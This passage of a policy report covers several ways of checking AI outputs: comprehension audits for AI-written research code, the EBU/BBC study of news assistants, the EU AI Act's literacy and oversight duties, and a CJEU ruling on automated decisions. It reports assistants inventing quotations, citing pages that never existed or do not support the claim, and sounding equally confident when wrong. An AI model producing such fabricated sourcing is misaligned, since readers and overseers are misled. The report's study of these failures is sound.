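This is a strong argument about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't weaken the case for accepting the proofs. Other researchers can use a proved theorem straight away, and people can study the proof later. How much is lost depends on whether anyone does, and companies that want publicity for new results have little reason to pay for that work.

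Understanding matters in a more practical way when no kernel can check the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) addresses the research that AI companies now hand over to AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-written work could overwhelm human review long before AI writes anything too difficult for an expert to follow.

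Suppose a careful reviewer can read 400 lines of code an hour, and a team's AI agents write 10,000 lines a day. Reviewing one day's output would take 25 hours, even if every line were easy. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, output had grown while human review comments per line of code had fallen. This is only indirect evidence that people read less, because fewer comments could also mean cleaner code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

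They propose to test the people instead of the code. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study it. They would then question the people responsible, as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis, and those people would have to answer without help from AI. As a group, the people questioned would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, and know the results well. They would not have to explain what inside the model makes it behave as it does, since nobody in the industry can reliably do that.

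If they failed, they would have to pause the work, and any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme at a leading AI company that makes understanding a condition for continuing work.

Sampling would keep the cost down and should be good at detecting widespread problems. If staff did not understand one contribution in ten, 20 random audits would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the figure were one in a hundred, the chance would be only 18 per cent. These chances would be higher if the auditors were good at choosing which contributions to examine.

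The threat of an audit might also change behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But Charlotin's list has grown steadily even though lawyers already face public hearings and fines, which is a reason for caution. An audit that staff knew was likely would probably be a stronger deterrent, since a busy lawyer may expect nobody to check.

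A bigger weakness is that people could prepare for the audit by asking a model to explain the code. They might then give fluent answers based on a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the code does. Auditors would have to know the work well enough to notice the mismatch, or ask people to predict what the code will do in a new situation and then run it to check.

Bodkin and colleagues write that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". A proof in Lean is a clear exception, since a person who understands the statement can safely accept a proof they have never read. Their claim is much more convincing for research code, because nobody has a formal statement of everything a training run should do.

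### Which outputs can people check?

A useful check compares the output with a reference that is independent of the model, and the reader must have the resources to make that comparison. Some kinds of output meet these conditions better than others.

| Output | What to check it against | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Court citation | Published law reports | Whether the case supports the argument |
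| Proof in Lean | The kernel | Whether the formal statement says what the author meant |
| Notice period | The statute | Which type of tenancy the tenant has |
| Computer program | Tests | What it will do in situations that nobody tested |
| Summary of a long file | The file | Whether the summary left out something important |
| Diagnosis | Further tests and the patient's progress | Whether to start treatment before the results arrive |

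Whether people check an output can depend on how much time and effort the check takes. The kernel checks every line of a proof, but an adviser who checked a summary thoroughly would have to read the whole file, after which she would hardly need the summary. She might instead check a few important points and accept some risk of error in the rest. For a diagnosis, the most reliable check may come too late to help the patient.

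Some outputs can't be checked against a known right answer. If a tenant asks whether to accept her landlord's offer or go to court, even the eventual result may not show whether the advice was good. An adviser reviewing the model's answer can still look up the cases it relies on, confirm the deadline and recalculate the costs, but she needs experience of such disputes to judge the landlord, the tenant and the odds. Answers about the news are also only partly checkable, because a reader can open the cited article but may not notice what the answer has left out.

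## Broadcasters check what assistants say about the news

In a 2026 survey of nine countries, 72 per cent of people who used AI for news trusted the answers, as Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. When asked why they use AI, 64 per cent chose faster and easier answers, and only 21 per cent chose more reliable information.

Two tests from August 2026 give different impressions of whether that trust is justified. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot identified the claim as false, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel,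 2026). Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots debunked most of these stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

The British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims, both before and after Full Fact had published articles on those images and claims. Publishing a correction on the web evidently doesn't guarantee that an assistant will use it.

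Both tests concentrated on false stories. Most people ask ordinary questions about the news, and the best evidence on those is a larger 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU was still quoting the study's figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

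### How the journalists scored the answers

For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. In May and June 2025 they asked each assistant 30 questions drawn from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

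Then 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

Of the 2,709 answers, 45 per cent had at least one significant fault. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant faults in 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy, at 20 per cent. The table gives the share of answers with each kind of significant fault. The "Facts" column excludes misquotations, and the last column covers only answers that contained a direct quotation.

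| Assistant | Any fault | Sourcing | Facts | Context | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini raised the overall figure considerably. Without it, about 34 per cent of answers had a significant fault. But Gemini had the lowest rate of factual errors, so an assistant that cites sources badly is not necessarily worse on the facts.

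In 54 per cent of its answers, Gemini credited a broadcaster without a link to support the attribution, compared with at most 4 per cent for any other assistant. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was responding to the request in the test questions to use the broadcaster's sources, which few people would add at home.

The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for an audience. The assistants' names were hidden, so the journalists couldn't favour one of the four, but they could still have been strict with all of them. Nobody rated ordinary news articles on the same scale, so we don't know how many of those would have had a significant fault.

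The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant fault fell from 51 to 37 per cent, more than chance would explain. The fall in accuracy faults, from 31 to 25 per cent, could be due to chance. The second round probably also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, where assistants do worst. All these figures describe products that are now well over a year old, including a free ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4o.

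### From a search to a link

An assistant with web search typically produces a sourced answer in four steps:

1. **Search:** software turns the question into one or more queries.
2. **Retrieval:** it collects pages, picks out passages that look relevant and adds them to the text the model receives.
3. **Drafting:** the model writes the answer token by token, drawing on these passages and on its parameters.
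4. **Linking:** the model adds markers that point to sources as it writes, or software matches statements to passages afterwards.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures of the result: how many statements have a citation, and whether the cited passages are enough to support them. The broadcasters found some statements with no citation and others whose cited passages were not enough to support them.

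Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, it credited several points to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but none of its five links led to CBC's site. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also produced links to pages that had never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that such links would make readers think it had quietly removed articles on controversial subjects.

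In other cases the cited page existed but did not support the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations". For example, ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but cited a Swiss report that described the EU as reluctant to criticise the country.

A claim can mislead even when a reader who checks the source finds some of its numbers there. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11 per cent. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86 per cent.

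An old page can also support a claim that is no longer true. Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 when it wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". The housing adviser could make the same mistake with a page about notice periods written before the law changed.

### Three quotations about a bin strike

A model writes quotations token by token, like the rest of its answer, so it may not copy the words exactly. The BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike. The study reproduces part of the answer, and all three quotations in that part were wrong.

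Perplexity attributed one of them to Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union, and linked to a BBC article. There, she complained of "savage pay cuts", worth as much as £8,000, which she said members could not afford "with no mitigation". In Perplexity's version, members "cannot withstand" "drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 "without any compensation". The amount is right, but almost all the distinctive wording has changed. The meaning has also shifted a little, because mitigation could include measures other than money.

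The other two quotations, one from the union and one from a council spokesperson, were not in the cited articles, and the BBC could not find them anywhere else. Perplexity appears to have made them up.

A reader could have caught all three by opening the links and searching each page for the quoted words. This takes about a minute and requires no knowledge of AI or of the strike. But someone who only skimmed the first article would have seen Graham's name and the £8,000 and probably concluded the quotation was genuine.

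### Do readers open the links?

A link is an explanation that lay readers can check, even if software added it after the model drafted the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, providing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but all of those sources were real and relevant.

Survey figures for how often people click through from a chatbot's answer to the original source differ, partly because they cover different groups. The trade publication Press Gazette reports that 42 per cent of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through, ranging from 26 per cent in Denmark to 56 per cent in South Korea. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives a figure of 4 per cent, but that is a share of everyone surveyed. Only 9 per cent of them used chatbots for news, so the figure among those users is about 44 per cent,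 close to Press Gazette's. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in general say they click through.

These figures are all self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are. People also click through for reasons other than checking the news. About half of the chatbot users who click through do so for more detail, although they are more likely than search engine users to want to verify the news.

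The journalists also reported that checking a single answer thoroughly could take several hours, far longer than most readers would spend. Perplexity made this harder by listing pages it hadn't used. Its answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three of them. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012.

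Designers could save readers some of this work by showing the evidence for each claim beside it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built such an interface for scientific papers. It splits a model's answer into claims, shows the matching evidence from the papers, and marks unsupported claims and points from the papers that the answer left out. They tested it with 26 NASA researchers, who edited 300-word drafts about Mars exploration written by a language model. Each researcher did one task with this interface and another with ordinary source citations.

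Trust in the model fell from 4.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale when people used the new interface, but their editing hardly changed. On a measure of how much of the draft they kept, where 1 means no changes, the average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with the new interface. People also found the new interface harder to use.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust did not lead people to rely on the model less. But their measure counts changed words and doesn't show whether the changes were correct. Someone who corrected a single false number would score almost the same as someone who left it in. The participants were also unpaid volunteers who were told to aim for 20 minutes per task. A better test would plant known errors in the drafts and count how many remained.

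### What thousands of answers can show

Even a careful reader learns little about an assistant from a few answers. If one answer in five has a significant accuracy fault, as in the broadcasters' study, someone who checks five answers has a 33 per cent chance of finding no such fault (0.8⁵). A person comparing two assistants would need to check about 300 answers from each to have a good chance of noticing that one has sourcing faults in 24 per cent of its answers and the other in 15 per cent. The broadcasters checked nearly 700 from each assistant.

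A large test can also show which questions are more likely to get faulty answers. Not counting sourcing problems, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant fault, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Readers with little time to check answers therefore have most reason to check those about fast-moving stories and disputed figures.

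The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Several broadcasters complained that the answers sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The EBU and BBC cite OpenAI researchers, who argue that training and testing reward models for guessing when they are uncertain, and who propose scoring that doesn't penalise models for expressing uncertainty.

Some of the study's examples are weaker evidence than they seem. When ChatGPT was asked in Canada whether Trump was starting a trade war, it answered that his main targets were Canada and Mexico. When Perplexity was asked in Belgium, it named the European Union. The EBU and BBC present this as different "facts" for different users, but the two answers came from different assistants. Testing whether location or language matters would require asking the same assistant the same question in both places.

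Testing by hand takes a lot of time. The journalists rated 3,062 answers, including some to local questions. At just one hour each, that would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. The results appeared more than four months after the assistants wrote the answers, and by then the free version of ChatGPT ran on a newer model. The EBU and BBC accept that they need a faster method if they want to test regularly.

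### Who can make the companies respond?

In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the murder. According to the cited BBC article, the new investigation had begun while his appeal was underway. The BBC journalist who rated the answer noted that such an error would lead to an editorial complaint. If the BBC had broadcast the error, the police could have complained and the BBC could have corrected it publicly. But ChatGPT answered in a private chat, so the police would normally never learn of the error, and a public correction might not reach the person who had read it.

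The broadcasters are an incomplete forum under Bovens's definition of accountability, because they can question the companies and publish a judgement but can't penalise them for a wrong answer. They have some leverage, though. Many block assistants from their websites and lifted the blocks only for the study. CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI, although over copyright rather than accuracy.

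The broadcasters asked AI companies to reduce errors, publish their results regularly for each language and market, and link prominently to original articles. When the EBU published *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), it also took its demands to regulators and planned to keep monitoring. In July 2026 it was still calling for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies, which suggests it did not think their voluntary efforts were enough.

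Broadcasters have their own reason to press for this, because they can lose trust over errors in AI summaries they didn't write. In BBC research from 2025, 42 per cent of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

The study also led to materials for developers and the public. The EBU and BBC published a toolkit that describes a good answer to a news question and lists the ways answers fail, such as unverifiable sourcing claims and an over-confident tone. It is meant to improve both the assistants and people's media literacy. The BBC has also published a guide to AI for young people, and the EBU and its partners launched the "Facts In, Facts Out" campaign, which Radiodays Europe describes.

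The study rated only assistants' answers, so it can't show whether any of these materials improve readers' judgments. The catalogue could plausibly help, because a reader who has learned that assistants alter quotations knows to search the linked page for the exact words. The BBC could test this by showing false and genuine quotations to pupils who have read its guide and pupils who haven't.

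## The European duty to support AI literacy

Organisations that use AI in the European Union have a legal duty to help their staff understand it, whereas the broadcasters' toolkit is voluntary. The duty dates from February 2025, when the first parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply. It would cover the housing charity if the charity were in the EU. In July 2026 the EU made the duty less demanding.

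### Two versions of Article 4

Under the Act, a provider develops and supplies an AI system, and a deployer uses one in its work. The charity would be a deployer, the company behind its chatbot would be a provider, and a tenant who receives a reply would be an affected person. Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow all three to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

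Long and Magerko's definition includes evaluating AI critically. The legal one puts more weight on awareness and doesn't mention judging a particular output.

The duty is in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the article before and after amendment.

| | February 2025 to July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
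|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", without a definition | None that the organisation has to guarantee |
| European Commission and member states | No role in this article | Help organisations comply, with practical examples from the Commission |

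Both versions cover staff and anyone else who operates AI on the organisation's behalf, so the charity's volunteers would count. Both also require the organisation to consider what these people already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. A charity whose tenants could lose their homes over a wrong date should therefore do more than a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus.

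The change is smaller than it may seem, because the old wording only required an organisation to do its best, not to guarantee a result. But it did give an authority a reason to ask whether the advisers knew enough. Suppose the charity shows its advisers a one-hour video, and afterwards none of them can spot an invented statute. Under the old wording, an authority could have argued that their literacy was insufficient and that the charity could have done better. Now the charity can reply that it took a measure and doesn't have to guarantee anyone's level of literacy.

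According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), complying with the new version means documenting training and awareness programmes, but not certifying individual competence. Such records show that people attended a course, but training trials found that a course can leave people more suspicious without making them better at finding errors. Neither version of Article 4 requires employers to test for this.

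### How the duty survived

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments to the Act. It would have replaced the employers' duty with a duty on the Commission and the member states to "encourage" providers and deployers to train their staff. The Commission argued that a single duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

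The Commission estimated that this change would have saved businesses more than any other in the package. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports a saving of €222.75 million, out of a total of up to €429.5 million a year. The estimate covers administrative costs, so it leaves out any harm that better-trained staff might have prevented. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. That reason is hard to accept for a change that would have removed a duty from every organisation that uses AI at work.

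The telecommunications industry supported the proposal. The consumer organisation BEUC criticised it, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted employers to keep the duty. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection bodies, recommended that any new duty on governments should "complement, not replace" the duty on organisations that develop and use AI. This makes sense, because the charity, unlike a ministry, knows which model its advisers use and what they use it for.

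National governments discussed the proposal in the Council, which must approve EU laws along with the Parliament. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that the Council's draft still relied on encouragement in late February. Estonia objected that every role needs digital skills, and that governments could support employers instead of taking over their duty. It added that the solution "does not have to be one-size-fits-all". I think this is the best answer to the Commission's main argument, since Article 4 already required employers to take their staff and their circumstances into account.

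The European Parliament also wanted to keep a duty on organisations, and said that governments should support AI literacy in the wider population. It adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

The final compromise is close to Estonia's suggestion. Organisations keep a duty, governments have to help them, and nobody has to guarantee a result. The explanatory text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) repeats the Commission's concern about the burden on smaller firms, but uses it to justify a lighter duty instead of none. The Commission's estimate that businesses would save €222.75 million assumed that the duty would disappear, so they will probably save less.

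The Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July. In its *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed the new Article 4 as a pragmatic adjustment, but as a learning platform it has an interest in employers having to train people.

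### Who enforces it?

Each member state has to name market surveillance authorities, which enforce most of the Act, including Article 4. Under the Act, a large company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 4, so the penalty for neglecting AI literacy depends on national law.

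Some countries have been slow to set up enforcement. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not named its national supervisor on 6 August 2026. In Bovens's terms, Danish employers had a duty but no designated forum to answer to. The Netherlands opened a consultation on its enforcement bill only in April 2026, according to SAIG (2026), an unofficial guide to the rules. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. We know of no fine under Article 4 so far.

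Advice has come faster than enforcement. SAIG reports that in October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published a four-step plan for AI literacy: identify, set objectives, implement and evaluate. For the evaluation step, an employer could use old drafts in the same kind of test that would suit the charity.

### Stricter rules for high-risk uses

The Act has more specific requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The amendments postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's main list. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, they now apply from 2 August 2028.

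Whether a language model counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting CVs, scoring exams, rating people's credit, and certain uses in law enforcement, border control and the courts. A system that only does a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, as a tool that scores job applicants does.

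The list probably does not include drafting letters to tenants, a lawyer's search for cases to cite, or a chatbot's answers about the news. So Article 4 is the only one of these duties that applies to much of the everyday work people do with language models, even when a mistake could lead to someone losing their home.

For high-risk systems, three articles connect literacy with the design of the system and the organisation of the work:

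- **Article 13** requires the provider to supply instructions. Where applicable, they must help the deployer interpret the output and use it appropriately, and they must describe the measures for human oversight.
- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.
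- **Article 26** requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules cover more of what an overseer needs than Article 4 does. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, the ability to override or stop the system provides causal power, and instructions and competence help with epistemic access. "Support" could include enough time and rest for the overseer to keep paying attention, which would help with self-control. The articles do less to ensure fitting intentions, since an employer could still pay a well-trained overseer by the number of cases she closes.

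Article 14's reliance on awareness is also rather optimistic, given how poorly the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan handled planted errors. A provider would need to test whether knowing about automation bias helps people resist it.

### Ranking 200 job applicants

Suppose a hotel chain buys a recruitment tool that a software company built on a language model, and uses it to rank 200 applicants for 20 interviews. The software company is then the provider, and the hotel chain is the deployer.

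| Article | Who has to act | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (applies now) | Both companies | Measures to support AI literacy among the people who run or use the tool |
| 13 and 15 | Software company | Instructions that state how accurate the tool is, how to interpret a ranking and how to oversee it |
| 14 | Software company | A design that lets a recruiter notice faults, resist automation bias, override a ranking and stop the tool |
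| 26(2) | Hotel chain | A competent, trained recruiter with the authority and support to oversee the tool |
| 26(5) and 26(6) | Hotel chain | Monitoring, suspension of the tool if it may pose a risk, and logs that it keeps for at least six months |
| 26(11) | Hotel chain | Notice to applicants that it is using the tool on them |

The tool might place an applicant 150th and add that she has "limited customer-facing experience". The recruiter can check this against her CV, but can't tell whether it is the reason the tool ranked her so low. The Commission acknowledges on its website that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring hard to assess. Article 13 requires information that helps people interpret the output, but it doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't explicitly require faithful explanations.

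Test results would be more useful to the recruiter than a reason for each applicant. The software company could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or age, and report how far the ranking moved. As in the hint experiments, if a change that shouldn't matter moves an applicant from 15th to 60th, the recruiter learns that it affects the ranking, whatever the tool's written reasons are.

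The recruiter also has to read some of the rejected applications. If she reads only the top 20, she may remove some weak candidates, but she will never see a good one ranked 150th. She could instead read 30 of the 180 rejected applications, chosen at random, without seeing their ranks. If 18 of the 180 deserved an interview, she would have about a 97 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. She would still have to recognise a good candidate, which takes experience of hotels and hiring more than knowledge of AI.

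If the hotel chain pasted the CVs into a general chatbot instead of using the special tool, it could take on many more duties. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The hotel chain would then be responsible for writing the technical documentation, assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and designing it for human oversight. The chatbot's maker wouldn't have to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

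Few hotels could do all this, so a short literacy course might be more useful if it taught managers not to rank applicants with a general chatbot than if it explained how the chatbot predicts tokens.

### Can oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, reviews 41 policies that provide for human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. Because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, an agency can adopt a tool that nobody would accept on its own.

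Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to review this evidence. He wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to the hotel chain. If its tool is biased against older applicants, a recruiter who approves nearly every ranking makes the process look fairer but doesn't correct the bias.

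In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when something goes wrong, the person nearest an automated system, such as its overseer, can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. Much of the public discussion then focused on the pilots' mistakes.

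Our recruiter could end up in the same position. Article 26 requires the hotel chain that employs her to assign oversight to someone competent and trained. The chain chose her, and its records will show that she approved the ranking. If a rejected applicant complains, the chain can blame her.

The Act partly addresses both criticisms. Human oversight is only one of its requirements for high-risk systems, alongside accuracy, risk management and an assessment before the system goes on sale. Article 14 treats oversight as especially important for risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. A provider can't lawfully sell a badly inaccurate ranking tool just because a recruiter will check it. The Act also places its duties, and the fines for breaking them, on the companies rather than the recruiter.

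Another reply is to expect overseers to fail and to organise the work accordingly. The legal scholar Johann Laux takes this view in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He also finds that the Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, the Act already requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would accept 30 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only 9 per cent would get past both. But both have seen the system's suggestion, so they may well make the same mistakes, and the true figure could be close to 30 per cent.

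These replies to Green hold only if somebody checks that oversight works. Article 14 gives authorities a basis for checking, because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". They could ask the software company for a trial in which recruiters check rankings with known errors, like the experiments on exam answers. Green's criticism will still apply if they instead accept a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias.

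The reply to Elish is weaker, because fining the company doesn't stop it from blaming or dismissing the recruiter. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for a bias that shows up only across thousands of rankings she has never seen, whereas a lawyer can fairly be held responsible for citing an invented case because a lawyer can look it up.

### New York's audits

New York City regulates the same kind of hiring tool without requiring anyone to be AI-literate. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

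The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 18/30, or 0.6. A recruiter who sees one application at a time couldn't calculate this ratio, however well she understood AI. The law sets no minimum ratio, so publishing a bad result doesn't by itself oblige the employer to drop the tool.

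*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace a person's judgment or outweigh every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so a company can avoid the audit by claiming that its recruiters make the real decisions. This resembles Green's worry, since the presence of a person can exempt the tool from scrutiny.

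The hotel chain would need both an audit and a trained overseer, because the audit can reveal a pattern across many applicants, while the overseer might notice that the tool has misread one person's CV.

### People who are nobody's staff

The Act's definition of AI literacy includes affected persons, but the duty in Article 4 doesn't extend to them. The hotel chain has to support the recruiter's literacy and consider the applicants when it does so, but it doesn't have to teach the applicants anything.

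The duty also does not cover people who use AI privately, because the Act does not count someone as a deployer when they use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The person who described her headache to a chatbot and the reader who asked about a bin strike therefore have no employer with a duty to prepare them. Exempting private users from obligations is sensible, since patients should not have to document their own training, but it leaves them dependent on schools, public campaigns and the design of the product.

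The Parliament's proposal to support literacy in the wider population would have helped a little. The final Article 4 mentions only support for the efforts of providers and deployers, although the explanatory text refers to EU digital skills frameworks for citizens and schools. The original Act had a broader aim. Its recital 20, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, connects AI literacy with fundamental rights and "democratic control".

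From December 2027, the hotel chain will have to tell the applicant in 150th place that it used a high-risk system on her. To challenge the result, she will also need to know what part the system played in it. Article 86 of the Act provides a separate right to an explanation for this purpose.

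## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already gives an applicant the right to an explanation if a machine alone decided her case. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on how much a company has to explain. The case concerned a credit-scoring system, not a language model, but the rule the court interpreted covers every kind of automated decision.

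### Ten euros a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

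The agency had told her what her score was and that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused to act. The city considered that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had supplied nothing new since the decision.

CK then went to court herself to have the decision enforced, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert said it had to disclose her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency would also have to give her a list of scores it had produced with the same rule over the surrounding twelve months.

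The Vienna court had good reason to want the agency's explanation checked. The score the agency had shown CK indicated very good credit, yet she was refused on the basis of an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month. The explanation, with its equal weights and good score, was plausible, but there were clear signs that it didn't accurately reflect how she had been assessed.

### What the company has to explain

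Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The word "actually" is the important one for this report, because it means a company can't satisfy the rule with a general account of credit scoring or a description of a method it didn't use. This comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, which the AI Act's rules on instructions for high-risk systems don't explicitly contain. If the agency's two assessments of CK did differ, it has to explain why.

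The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just send the formula or describe every step of the calculation. Suppose a score starts at 500, adds 5 points for every €1,000 of yearly income, and adds 40 for at least two years at the same address. The contract requires 620. An applicant who earns €18,000 and moved a year ago scores 590. She could work out from this formula why she was refused, but probably not from one with fifty factors. Even then, she could understand the sentence "with two years at your address, you would have been accepted". The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept information of this kind, and added that a company must explain its decision even if its system is complicated.

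Without the formula, an expert can't recalculate CK's score to check whether the explanation is true. The ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this, because someone with the power to order disclosure can see the formula even if CK never does. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this.

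The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the CJEU does not settle the dispute itself. The Vienna court still had to decide what the agency must tell CK.

### When a person also had a hand in it

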